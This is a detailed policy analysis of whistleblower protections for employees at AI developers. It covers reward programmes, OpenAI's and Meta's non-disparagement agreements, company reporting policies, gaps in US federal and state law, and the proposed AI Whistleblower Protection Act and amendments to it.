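The SEC pays an award when a whistleblower's voluntary, original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The total award must be 10–30% of the money collected. The SEC normally pays the full 30% when it expects that to be $5 million or less, unless the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably, interfered with the company's internal reporting system or gave only limited help. For larger awards, it considers how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It may also pay more to someone who reported internally first. A whistleblower receives no award if the SEC collects no money, as happened in one 2025 case even though the person had saved staff significant time.

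Under the False Claims Act, a company can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the Justice Department joins the case and 25–30% if it does not. If the government loses $10 million and recovers $30 million, ignoring penalties, the whistleblower receives $4.5–7.5 million with the department's help or $7.5–9 million without it. Whistleblowers are often better off with the smaller share, because a settlement is much more likely when the department joins.

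The two programmes have recently moved in opposite directions. SEC awards fell from $255 million in fiscal year 2024 to about $60 million in 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 False Claims Act lawsuits in 2025, and the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that the year's settlements and judgments also reached a record total. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) shows that this total includes large judgments under appeal, among them $1.6 billion against a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, so some of the money may never be paid.

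The False Claims Act's reward system also faces a constitutional challenge. A Florida court ruled it unconstitutional, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in September 2026, as Littler's *Don't Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026) reports. The appeals court left other constitutional objections undecided, and Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* predicts that someone will take the case to the Supreme Court.

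### Whether rewards work

Money seems to have influenced eight of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, and it may have been the only motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. These cases are weak evidence of what people would do if rewards were widely available.

Dyck and colleagues found a better way to test whether rewards lead employees to expose fraud. False Claims Act rewards are available only for fraud against the government, which is a major customer in health care but not in most industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the possibilities that staff in regulated industries are more sensitive to wrongdoing and that health care companies have flatter hierarchies. But they found no sign that employees exposed more fraud after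 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection against dismissal. In a 2010 summary of the paper, they argued for extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. Congress created the SEC programme later that year.

Business groups and their lawyers have campaigned to limit rewards. Hutt and Dolinsky (2011) proposed a cap on awards and an incentive to report internally in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute. Their law firm, Akin Gump, argues in *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* that companies set up internal systems to catch problems early, and that rewards encourage employees to bypass them. The firm would limit awards to 10% for anyone who sued without using those systems first. Other critics expect rewards to attract baseless claims from disgruntled employees, which would waste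 the time of regulators and innocent companies.

Dey and colleagues tested both objections using three appeals court decisions that made False Claims Act lawsuits more lucrative in some parts of the country. Compared with courts elsewhere, the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department's average investigation became 36.5% longer, though it should have dismissed the extra cases quickly if they were mostly baseless. The shares of cases that it joined and that ended in settlement each rose by about 3%. Dyck and colleagues likewise found a smaller proportion of frivolous lawsuits in health care than in other industries.

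The share of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing did not fall either. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers could not see complaints that companies resolved without a lawsuit. But a strict rule requiring employees to report internally first would warn a dishonest manager that someone had noticed the problem and give the manager time to destroy evidence.

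Payment could also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. According to Beri and Baker, experiments on this point conflict. They think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks, as long as the office rarely penalises a company over a false report. If false reports often led to fines, companies would have less reason to obey the law, because they could expect a fine whether or not they complied.

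Rewards may also deter wrongdoing. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found that the SEC programme made financial fraud 12–22% less likely, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. The article also mentions a Bloomberg investigation that accused the programme of often ignoring its own rules and enriching law firms that hired former officials.

For a typical whistleblower, the reward may cover the financial damage. Dey and colleagues estimate an expected reward of about $140,000 under the False Claims Act and a long-term income loss of about $6,500 a year. However, they estimated income from typical earnings in each person's neighbourhood, so they would have missed any pay cut that did not lead the person to move.

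AI researchers often have much more to lose, which is one reason Beri and Baker suggest paying them more than 30% of the penalty unless it is very large. A percentage award is worth nothing if the developer broke only its own safety policy and no law imposes a fine. Even with a $1 million fine, a 30% award would be $300,000, which may be less than a senior researcher earns in a year.

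## Contracts, company policies and retaliation at AI companies

Developers can use the contracts that employees sign when they join and leave to discourage reports before anyone considers making one. They can also make reporting easier by setting up internal channels, but employees have to trust the company to run them fairly.

### How contracts keep people quiet

A confidentiality clause forbids employees from sharing information the company has not published. The wording is often so broad that an employee can't tell whether it covers a report to a regulator. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says that a court might refuse to enforce such a clause against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could deter people even if the company would lose.

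A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism, even if it reveals no confidential information. A former employee could breach one by citing a published fact about the company and calling it dangerous.

Equity (shares, or rights to them) gives employees more to lose by speaking out. They usually earn it over several years, and they lose whatever has not yet vested if the company dismisses them. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Vested equity is normally safe, but a contract that lets the company take it back gives the company power over people who have already left. The company also does not need to sue them, because it can withhold the money.

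### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign exit paperwork with very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement provisions, or lose their vested equity. Anyone who signed would have had to indefinitely avoid criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. The equity he risked was worth about $1.7 million according to Gantt, writing for the labour law blog OnLabor, and nearly $2 million according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

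The news site Vox made the terms public in May 2024. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions, and it has since dropped the requirement. It now tells outside reviewers that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where the promise is mutual. Its confidentiality clauses can still limit some public disclosures, but not reports made internally or to regulators. OpenAI's promise did not stop other developers from writing similar contracts, as Bullock and Arnold observe, and only a statute that voids such terms could do that.

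Meta has enforced an agreement of this kind. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta began arbitration, arguing that she had broken the non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Her case did not concern the safety testing of AI models, but it may discourage Meta's AI staff from speaking out.

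### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

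1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees can raise concerns with the public as well as with those recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets.
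4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The companies have made the most progress on the first commitment. OpenAI had already withdrawn its exit terms, and Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Both companies also offer anonymous reporting, but the reports go to their own staff, whereas the signers wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body. By mid-2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published a general promise like the fourth commitment.

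In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements over concerns that the wording appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts. The complaint also alleged that employees had to give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to Longterm Wiki. A requirement to ask permission could do more damage than a ban on public criticism, because the company would learn of a report before the regulator did.

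OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for details of its whistleblower protections. No outcome of the SEC complaint has become public, but the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so this doesn't show that the agreements were lawful.

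### What the companies have published

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the complaint. Anthropic followed in December 2025. By mid-2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs, so outsiders know about them mainly from general codes of conduct and answers to the Future of Life Institute's surveys. xAI's answers date from the previous round, the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

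| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct, harassment policy | None |
| Who may report | Staff, contractors and others providing services | Staff, board members and apparently research partners | Staff and extended workforce | Employees | Employees |
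| About what | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the safety framework | Breaches of law or the safety framework, other safety concerns, misleading claims (survey) | Breaches of the safety framework, catastrophic dangers (planned) | Breaches of law (survey) |
| To whom | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Several internal channels | Governance staff and two AI executives (planned) | Managers, HR, Legal, public authorities (survey) |
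| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes (survey) | Yes (planned) | Yes, but no technical safeguards specified (survey) |
| Deadlines | 2 business days to acknowledge, 30 days to update, for misconduct | None published | None published | None published | None (survey) |
| Board | Compliance may escalate to a board committee | No separate channel found | Separate channel for complaints about executives, by the Institute's scoring | No separate channel found | No separate channel found |

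OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. An investigator examines credible reports of misconduct by gathering documents and interviewing the people involved. After closing some kinds of case, OpenAI may contact the whistleblower 30 to 45 days later to ask about retaliation. The Compliance team and subject experts review AI safety concerns without a formal investigation, considering whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may then escalate the concern to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

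If an engineer found that colleagues had tested a weaker version of a model than the one released, it could matter a great deal whether the engineer reported this as misconduct or as a safety concern. An investigator could demand an explanation for alleged misconduct, whereas Compliance might respond to a safety concern by concluding that the appropriate managers had approved the decision, which may be exactly what worried the engineer. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind listed misleading statements to outsiders and gaps between public claims and internal practice among the concerns their policies explicitly covered, but OpenAI did not.

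The new policy is still much broader than OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which covered AI safety only when someone broke a law or a company policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for companies to publish these policies, had reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts eight of them as at least partly met and calls the new policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. OpenAI says it began the revision before receiving the recommendations.

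AIWI also found gaps in OpenAI's policy. Employees have no stated right to appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. Outside the European Union, the policy does not require a whistleblower's consent before OpenAI shares information that could identify them. The promise not to retaliate may also add little to existing law, because a US company's internal policy usually gives employees no enforceable rights unless it does so explicitly.

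Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The company handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Employees can report anonymously through an outside platform, and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Both are company executives, so an employee who believed the leadership had agreed to ignore the framework would have reason to go elsewhere. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first leading AI company to promise continuing checks on its reporting system, including outside reviews, although Anthropic did not specify what it would measure.

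Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that is not public. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a separate procedure for AI risks, under which all reports would reach its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Those executives would understand the technical details, but some reports are likely to be about their own decisions.

The Institute scored each company's policy on 29 points drawn from international standards and AI-specific concerns. The average scores out of 10 were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google DeepMind, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. The small differences at the top mean little. Google DeepMind and Meta earned many of their points for survey answers that outsiders can't check against the companies' policies. Two of OpenAI's scores also conflict with its published policy. It received zero for anonymous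 two-way reporting, although its Integrity Line provides this, and full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, although the policy doesn't describe one.

### Whether the channels work

A good whistleblowing policy can still fail if nobody uses it or managers ignore it. AIWI therefore also asks companies to publish results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, and the share of whistleblowers who later left. All nine developers in the 2026 index scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. By contrast, AIWI's open call for publication, *AI Companies*, cites a study of 70 Dutch firms in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

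AIWI's interviews and survey suggest that many insiders don't know about their employers' reporting systems or don't trust them. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, for using an official channel. A former insider said that managers were automatically told which employees had taken part in whistleblowing training. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually distrustful, so these accounts can't show how common such fears are.

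Reporting internally carries a particular risk of retaliation. AIWI cites SEC data in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same population, people who started internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC. The two groups differ, so this is only a rough guide, but the direction makes sense because managers can't punish someone for a report they don't know about.

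### A disputed dismissal

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. She had been on leave, and OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her contributions and said her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues, who include AIWI's co-leader Karl Koch, describe the case as part of a pattern of AI companies silencing insiders, but they concede that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation.

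The public facts fit both accounts. A company that wanted to remove a critic might use a discrimination complaint as a pretext. A colleague might also have had a genuine complaint, and Beiermeister's views on a product would be no defence against it. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because raising objections is part of a safety executive's job, and almost any dismissal would come soon after one.

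Better evidence would include the date of the colleague's complaint, messages between the people who decided to fire her, and OpenAI's treatment of other employees accused of similar conduct. OpenAI holds most of this material and has legitimate reasons to keep some of it private, including the colleague's interests. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* explains that an employee in California has to show that retaliation contributed to the dismissal, which is difficult without the company's internal communications. In the European Union, the employer, which has the records, has to prove that it did not retaliate.

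A retaliation claim can fail even when the employee's report was accurate. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in Britain, reported a manager whom Google later sacked for gross misconduct. She then lost her job and told an employment tribunal that this was retaliation for her report. Google said it was part of a normal restructuring, and the judge dismissed all three of her claims.

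Subtler forms of retaliation are even harder to prove. A manager can leave someone out of meetings, give them duller work or write a lukewarm review, and each decision may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's policy forbids isolating a person for raising a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Retaliation could be easier to detect in data on many employees than in any single case. If people who raised safety concerns left twice as often as colleagues in similar jobs, that could be a sign of retaliation, though people who are already unhappy may be more likely both to complain and to leave.

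### The case for confidentiality

Developers have reasons for secrecy other than hiding danger. A competitor could save a great deal of money by learning how a model was trained, and Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad whistleblower law might let a disgruntled employee hand over such secrets without being punished. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic nevertheless supported SB 53, which includes such protections.

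An employee who publicly describes a flaw in a model's safeguards, or in the servers that store the model, could help attackers exploit it before the company fixes it.

Secrecy can also protect frank discussion. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made in good faith, with sound reasoning and proper debate. If researchers expected every internal memo to reach a newspaper, some would stop putting their doubts in writing. Regulators would then find less evidence when they investigated.

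These are arguments for protecting particular information, so they don't apply to an agreement that forbids criticism based on public facts, or to a threat against equity that an employee has already earned. They also don't explain why a company would withhold its whistleblowing policy, since such policies, as AIWI notes, contain procedures rather than trade secrets.

One compromise is to protect confidential disclosures only when they go to the government or stay inside the company. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, takes this approach to reports of danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the draft California report, proposes a dedicated state hotline or office for AI disclosures. This would assure companies that officials were handling their information securely, and it would reduce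 the risk of leaks to competitors.

The compromise works only if the authority can understand a report and is willing to act on it. Preliminary results from AIWI's survey show that very few insiders trust the government to respond quickly and knowledgeably. If officials ignored a well-founded warning, an employee protected only when speaking to them would have no safe way to take it further. The fourth "Right to Warn" commitment was meant for this situation. European law also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

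An employee who is unsure whether there is a problem may be able to get advice without disclosing anything confidential. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously put questions to independent experts. The engineer could ask whether a test on a weaker model is good evidence about a stronger one, and use the answer to decide whether to report.

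## What general US law protects, and the federal bill

Most private employees in the United States work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. That includes reporting a danger, unless a particular statute or court doctrine forbids it. The Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that these exceptions form a patchwork. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects. These protect a railway worker who reports a safety hazard, for example, and a food factory worker who reports a breach of food safety law, but there is no equivalent law for AI.

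State courts also typically forbid companies to fire someone for a reason that violates clearly established public policy. This rule often protects whistleblowing that makes the public safer or helps enforce the law. But the doctrine varies by state, and even a lawyer may struggle to predict how a particular court would apply it. Employees have to decide whether to report before any court has considered their case, so the doctrine offers them little reassurance.

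### One skipped test under four federal laws

Suppose a developer has publicly promised to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons. An engineer learns that the company skipped the test before releasing its latest model, tells someone, and loses their job.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. It could help the engineer if the developer's shares trade publicly, as Google's and Meta's do, and if the engineer reasonably believed that the company had misled investors about the test. The engineer could argue this more easily if the promise appeared in a document for investors rather than only in a blog post.

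The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers securities violations, including cases where a privately held company deceives its investors. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, however, its ban on retaliation has protected only people who reported to the SEC. Dodd-Frank would not help the engineer if they were fired after telling only a manager. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements.

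The False Claims Act forbids retaliation against people who try to stop fraud on the government. The engineer might have a case if the developer sold the model to a federal agency under a contract that required the test, then billed the agency as though it had run the test. If all the customers were private, the Act would not apply.

Workplace safety law protects employees who complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace hazards. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon mainly endangers people outside the company, so this law probably doesn't protect the engineer. An employee who reported an untested robot in the company's warehouse would have a better claim.

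The engineer's protection therefore depends on whom the company deceived. Skipping the same test might be securities fraud at one developer, contract fraud at another and neither at a third, even if all three models were equally dangerous.

### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose new model can plan devastating cyberattacks after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards). Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to defeat, releases the model and misrepresents its test results in public. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that applies after a disaster, but before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has done anything illegal. An employee who reported the results to the government in confidence might have no legal recourse if the company fired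 them.

The Hugging Face break-in raises the same difficulty. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who had foreseen the danger and warned a government body.

California matters most because most of the leading US developers have their headquarters there. Its general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside the company. It does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

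SB 53 has narrowed this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework included the skipped biological weapons test, the company may have broken state law, and section 1102.5 would cover a report of the violation. But if the framework promised the test only "where appropriate", the engineer would again have no violation of law to report.

New York's general law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers reports of legal violations and of activities that the employee reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before they go to the authorities, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious dangers. Illinois also protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific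 danger to public health or safety, as the Institute for Law and AI points out, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only exception among the states.

A danger standard suits an engineer who has seen a model give working instructions for a weapon and can point to that specific danger. It is less suited to an engineer who knows only that the company skipped a test, because without the test they can't say whether the model is dangerous. This engineer could strengthen the report with other evidence, such as worrying results from an earlier version of the model, but a rule against skipping promised tests or lying about them would protect them more reliably.

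### Contractors, journalists and trade secrets

Courts and agencies have sometimes read whistleblower laws so narrowly that people with valuable information lost their protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley were dismissed, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress responded in 2010 by extending the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

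Another statute protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report, among other things, substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. This could help staff at a developer that sells models to the government, although the company might argue that the danger was unrelated to the contract. Newsroom America reported that a Senate bill to expand whistleblower protections for contractors appeared on the House's agenda on 30 November 2026.

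Former employees have no job to lose, but their former employer can still sue them, blacklist them or withhold money. New York's law expressly covers former employees and individual contractors, while California's general law is written for employees.

These statutes rarely protect someone who goes straight to a journalist. California and New York protect reports to the employer or to public authorities, and Dodd-Frank protects reports to the SEC. An engineer who told a newspaper about the skipped test would usually have to rely on protections developed by courts or on the company's reluctance to attract more publicity.

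The engineer might also face a trade secret claim. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that a company makes reasonable efforts to protect. Wrongfully disclosing one can lead to a lawsuit or criminal charges. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

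This immunity has the same gap as California's general law. The engineer could give test logs to a regulator if they suspected fraud, but they would have no clear immunity if they complained that a lawful release was dangerous. Pointing the regulator to the logs instead of copying them would reduce the risk.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill has five main parts.

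The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays them for work, so it would also apply to a hospital or bank that uses AI. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

Whistleblowers may report security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. They may also report violations of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They do not have to be right, as long as their belief is reasonable.

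The federal bill protects whistleblowers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They can also report within the company to a supervisor or someone they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem. The bill covers people who testify or assist in official investigations, but it does not protect reports to journalists or campaign groups.

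Under the federal bill, someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A successful whistleblower would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer on a salary of $400,000 who was out of work for a year could receive $800,000 in back pay. The bill offers no reward for the report itself.

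No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive these rights. An employer also could not force a whistleblower into arbitration, a private alternative to court, before they sought relief under the bill.

The bill uses the same rules of proof as an aviation whistleblower law. The employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, which is easier than proving it was the main reason. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

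The time limits need clearer drafting. The bill bars lawsuits filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the whistleblower learns the relevant facts, and it bars all lawsuits after ten years. Gitau and colleagues assume that the later of the first two limits applies. That is probably the intention, because the ten-year limit would otherwise have no effect, but the bill does not specify this. The aviation law also gives people only 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and the bill sets no different deadline for that step. An employee who relied on the six-year limit might have missed the 90-day deadline years earlier.

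The table compares how the bill and the two state laws would apply to the engineer. The first four rows assume the engineer has a reasonable belief and reports it to a manager or a suitable public authority.

| What the engineer reports | California's general law | New York's general law | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the test broke a federal law | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Skipping the test broke only a state law | Protected | Protected | Not protected on that ground |
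| No law required the test, but the model is seriously dangerous | Not protected | Protected | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| No law required the test, and nobody knows whether the model is dangerous | Not protected | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Any of these, but only to a journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Bullock and Arnold concluded that the bill follows almost all of the Institute for Law and AI's drafting advice. The advice was to protect good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers, cover contractors as well as employees, and make contractual waivers of these rights unenforceable. The provision on waivers matters because some state laws forbid only a "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing, a phrase that probably would not cover a non-disclosure agreement with one employee.

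The Institute also recommended a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a government office that can handle sensitive information securely. S. 1792 does not create one, so an engineer would have to work out which agency might understand a report about a skipped biological weapons test.

Trade secrets also remain a problem because the bill forbids retaliation only for a "lawful act". If the engineer gave a regulator confidential records about a dangerous but legal release, the company could argue that the trade secret immunity did not apply and that the disclosure was therefore unlawful. A court might reject this argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

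### The bill's progress and its rivals

S. 1792 is not law as of December 2026. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists the bill as still with the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions and records no hearings or other committee work. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If S. 1792 has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

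A broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, appeared as a discussion draft in June 2026. It offers remedies like those in S. 1792, including double back pay, but only to people who report a violation of federal AI law (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this limit a serious defect. Most of the relevant employees work in California, which already protects reports of illegal conduct, so he thinks the section would add little.

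Bullock is probably right about California, but the section could help employees elsewhere. The draft would also require large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. Skipping a promised test could then violate federal law, and an engineer in a state with weak protections could report it safely. These provisions would not help an engineer whose company followed its framework but still released something dangerous.

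On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, without the whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post from the Canary Institute, calls the omission odd, because the bill would create a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report an incident. The post argues that employees could use the channel but could not keep their jobs afterwards. This is too pessimistic for California, where state law already protects reports of federal violations, so each new federal duty on developers would widen what employees can safely report. Employees in many other states could use the new channel but would not be protected if they did.

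*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals on advanced AI in Congress by December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but the paper mentions no whistleblower provisions in any of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency as the main requirements of the SAFE AI Act, and it doesn't mention whistleblower provisions either. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so they could add protections.

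A narrower bill might help the engineer more. In October 2026, Trahan joined Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat, and Tom Kean, a Republican, in proposing protection for people who disclose wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The FTC polices deceptive business practices, which could include a developer falsely telling customers that it had run a test, whether or not the model was dangerous.

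### Proposals to widen the bill

Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI in July 2026, support S. 1792 but want to amend it. Three of the four made the case to a wider audience in August. They first object to the requirement that a company failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger. They say no other federal whistleblower law has this condition and the bill does not define it. A company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the whistleblower had no protection. They would keep only the "substantial and specific danger" standard, which has protected federal employees for decades.

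The condition may be meant to spare a company that has found a danger and is dealing with it properly. But the engineer often can't see everything managers are doing about a problem. Removing the condition would let the engineer report the danger and leave the government to judge the company's response.

The proposed amendment would also protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law, and would name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of protected reports. California, New York, Illinois and Colorado have moved faster than Congress, so without this change an employee could report a breach of the most relevant law and get no protection from the federal statute.

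Gitau and colleagues also propose covering anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which could include outside evaluators. Someone at an organisation like METR, for example, may test a model before release and discover that the developer has published only the favourable results. The bill might not count that person as the developer's employee or contractor, because they work for METR and the developer may not be paying METR at all. This proposal seems one of the strongest in the paper, since developers are starting to give evaluators much deeper access.

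Several amendments respond to pressures that are common at AI companies:

- **Equity.** Courts have not settled whether lost pay includes shares that an employee has not yet earned. The amended bill would say that it does. For a senior researcher, these shares could be worth more than double salary.
- **Immigration status.** Many AI researchers depend on their employer for a visa. The amendment would forbid retaliation that affects their right to stay in the country.
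- **Contracts.** The bill stops a company from using a contract to remove its protections, but does not punish it for trying. Gitau and colleagues would forbid companies to impede or discourage reports, as the SEC's rule does.
- **Refusal and assistance.** An employee could refuse an order that they reasonably believed was illegal, or help a colleague make a report.

They also want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. This would help in cases like Beiermeister's, where the company holds most of the evidence. But safety staff raise concerns routinely, so the presumption could apply to nearly all their dismissals, including justified ones, and companies would need good records to rebut it.

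Under the federal bill, the Department of Labor could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a developer with $5 billion in revenue. Managers could face fines of up to $10,000 and, for deliberate retaliation, up to a year in prison, or five years in the worst cases. Existing law already makes it a federal crime to retaliate, but only against people who give a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence.

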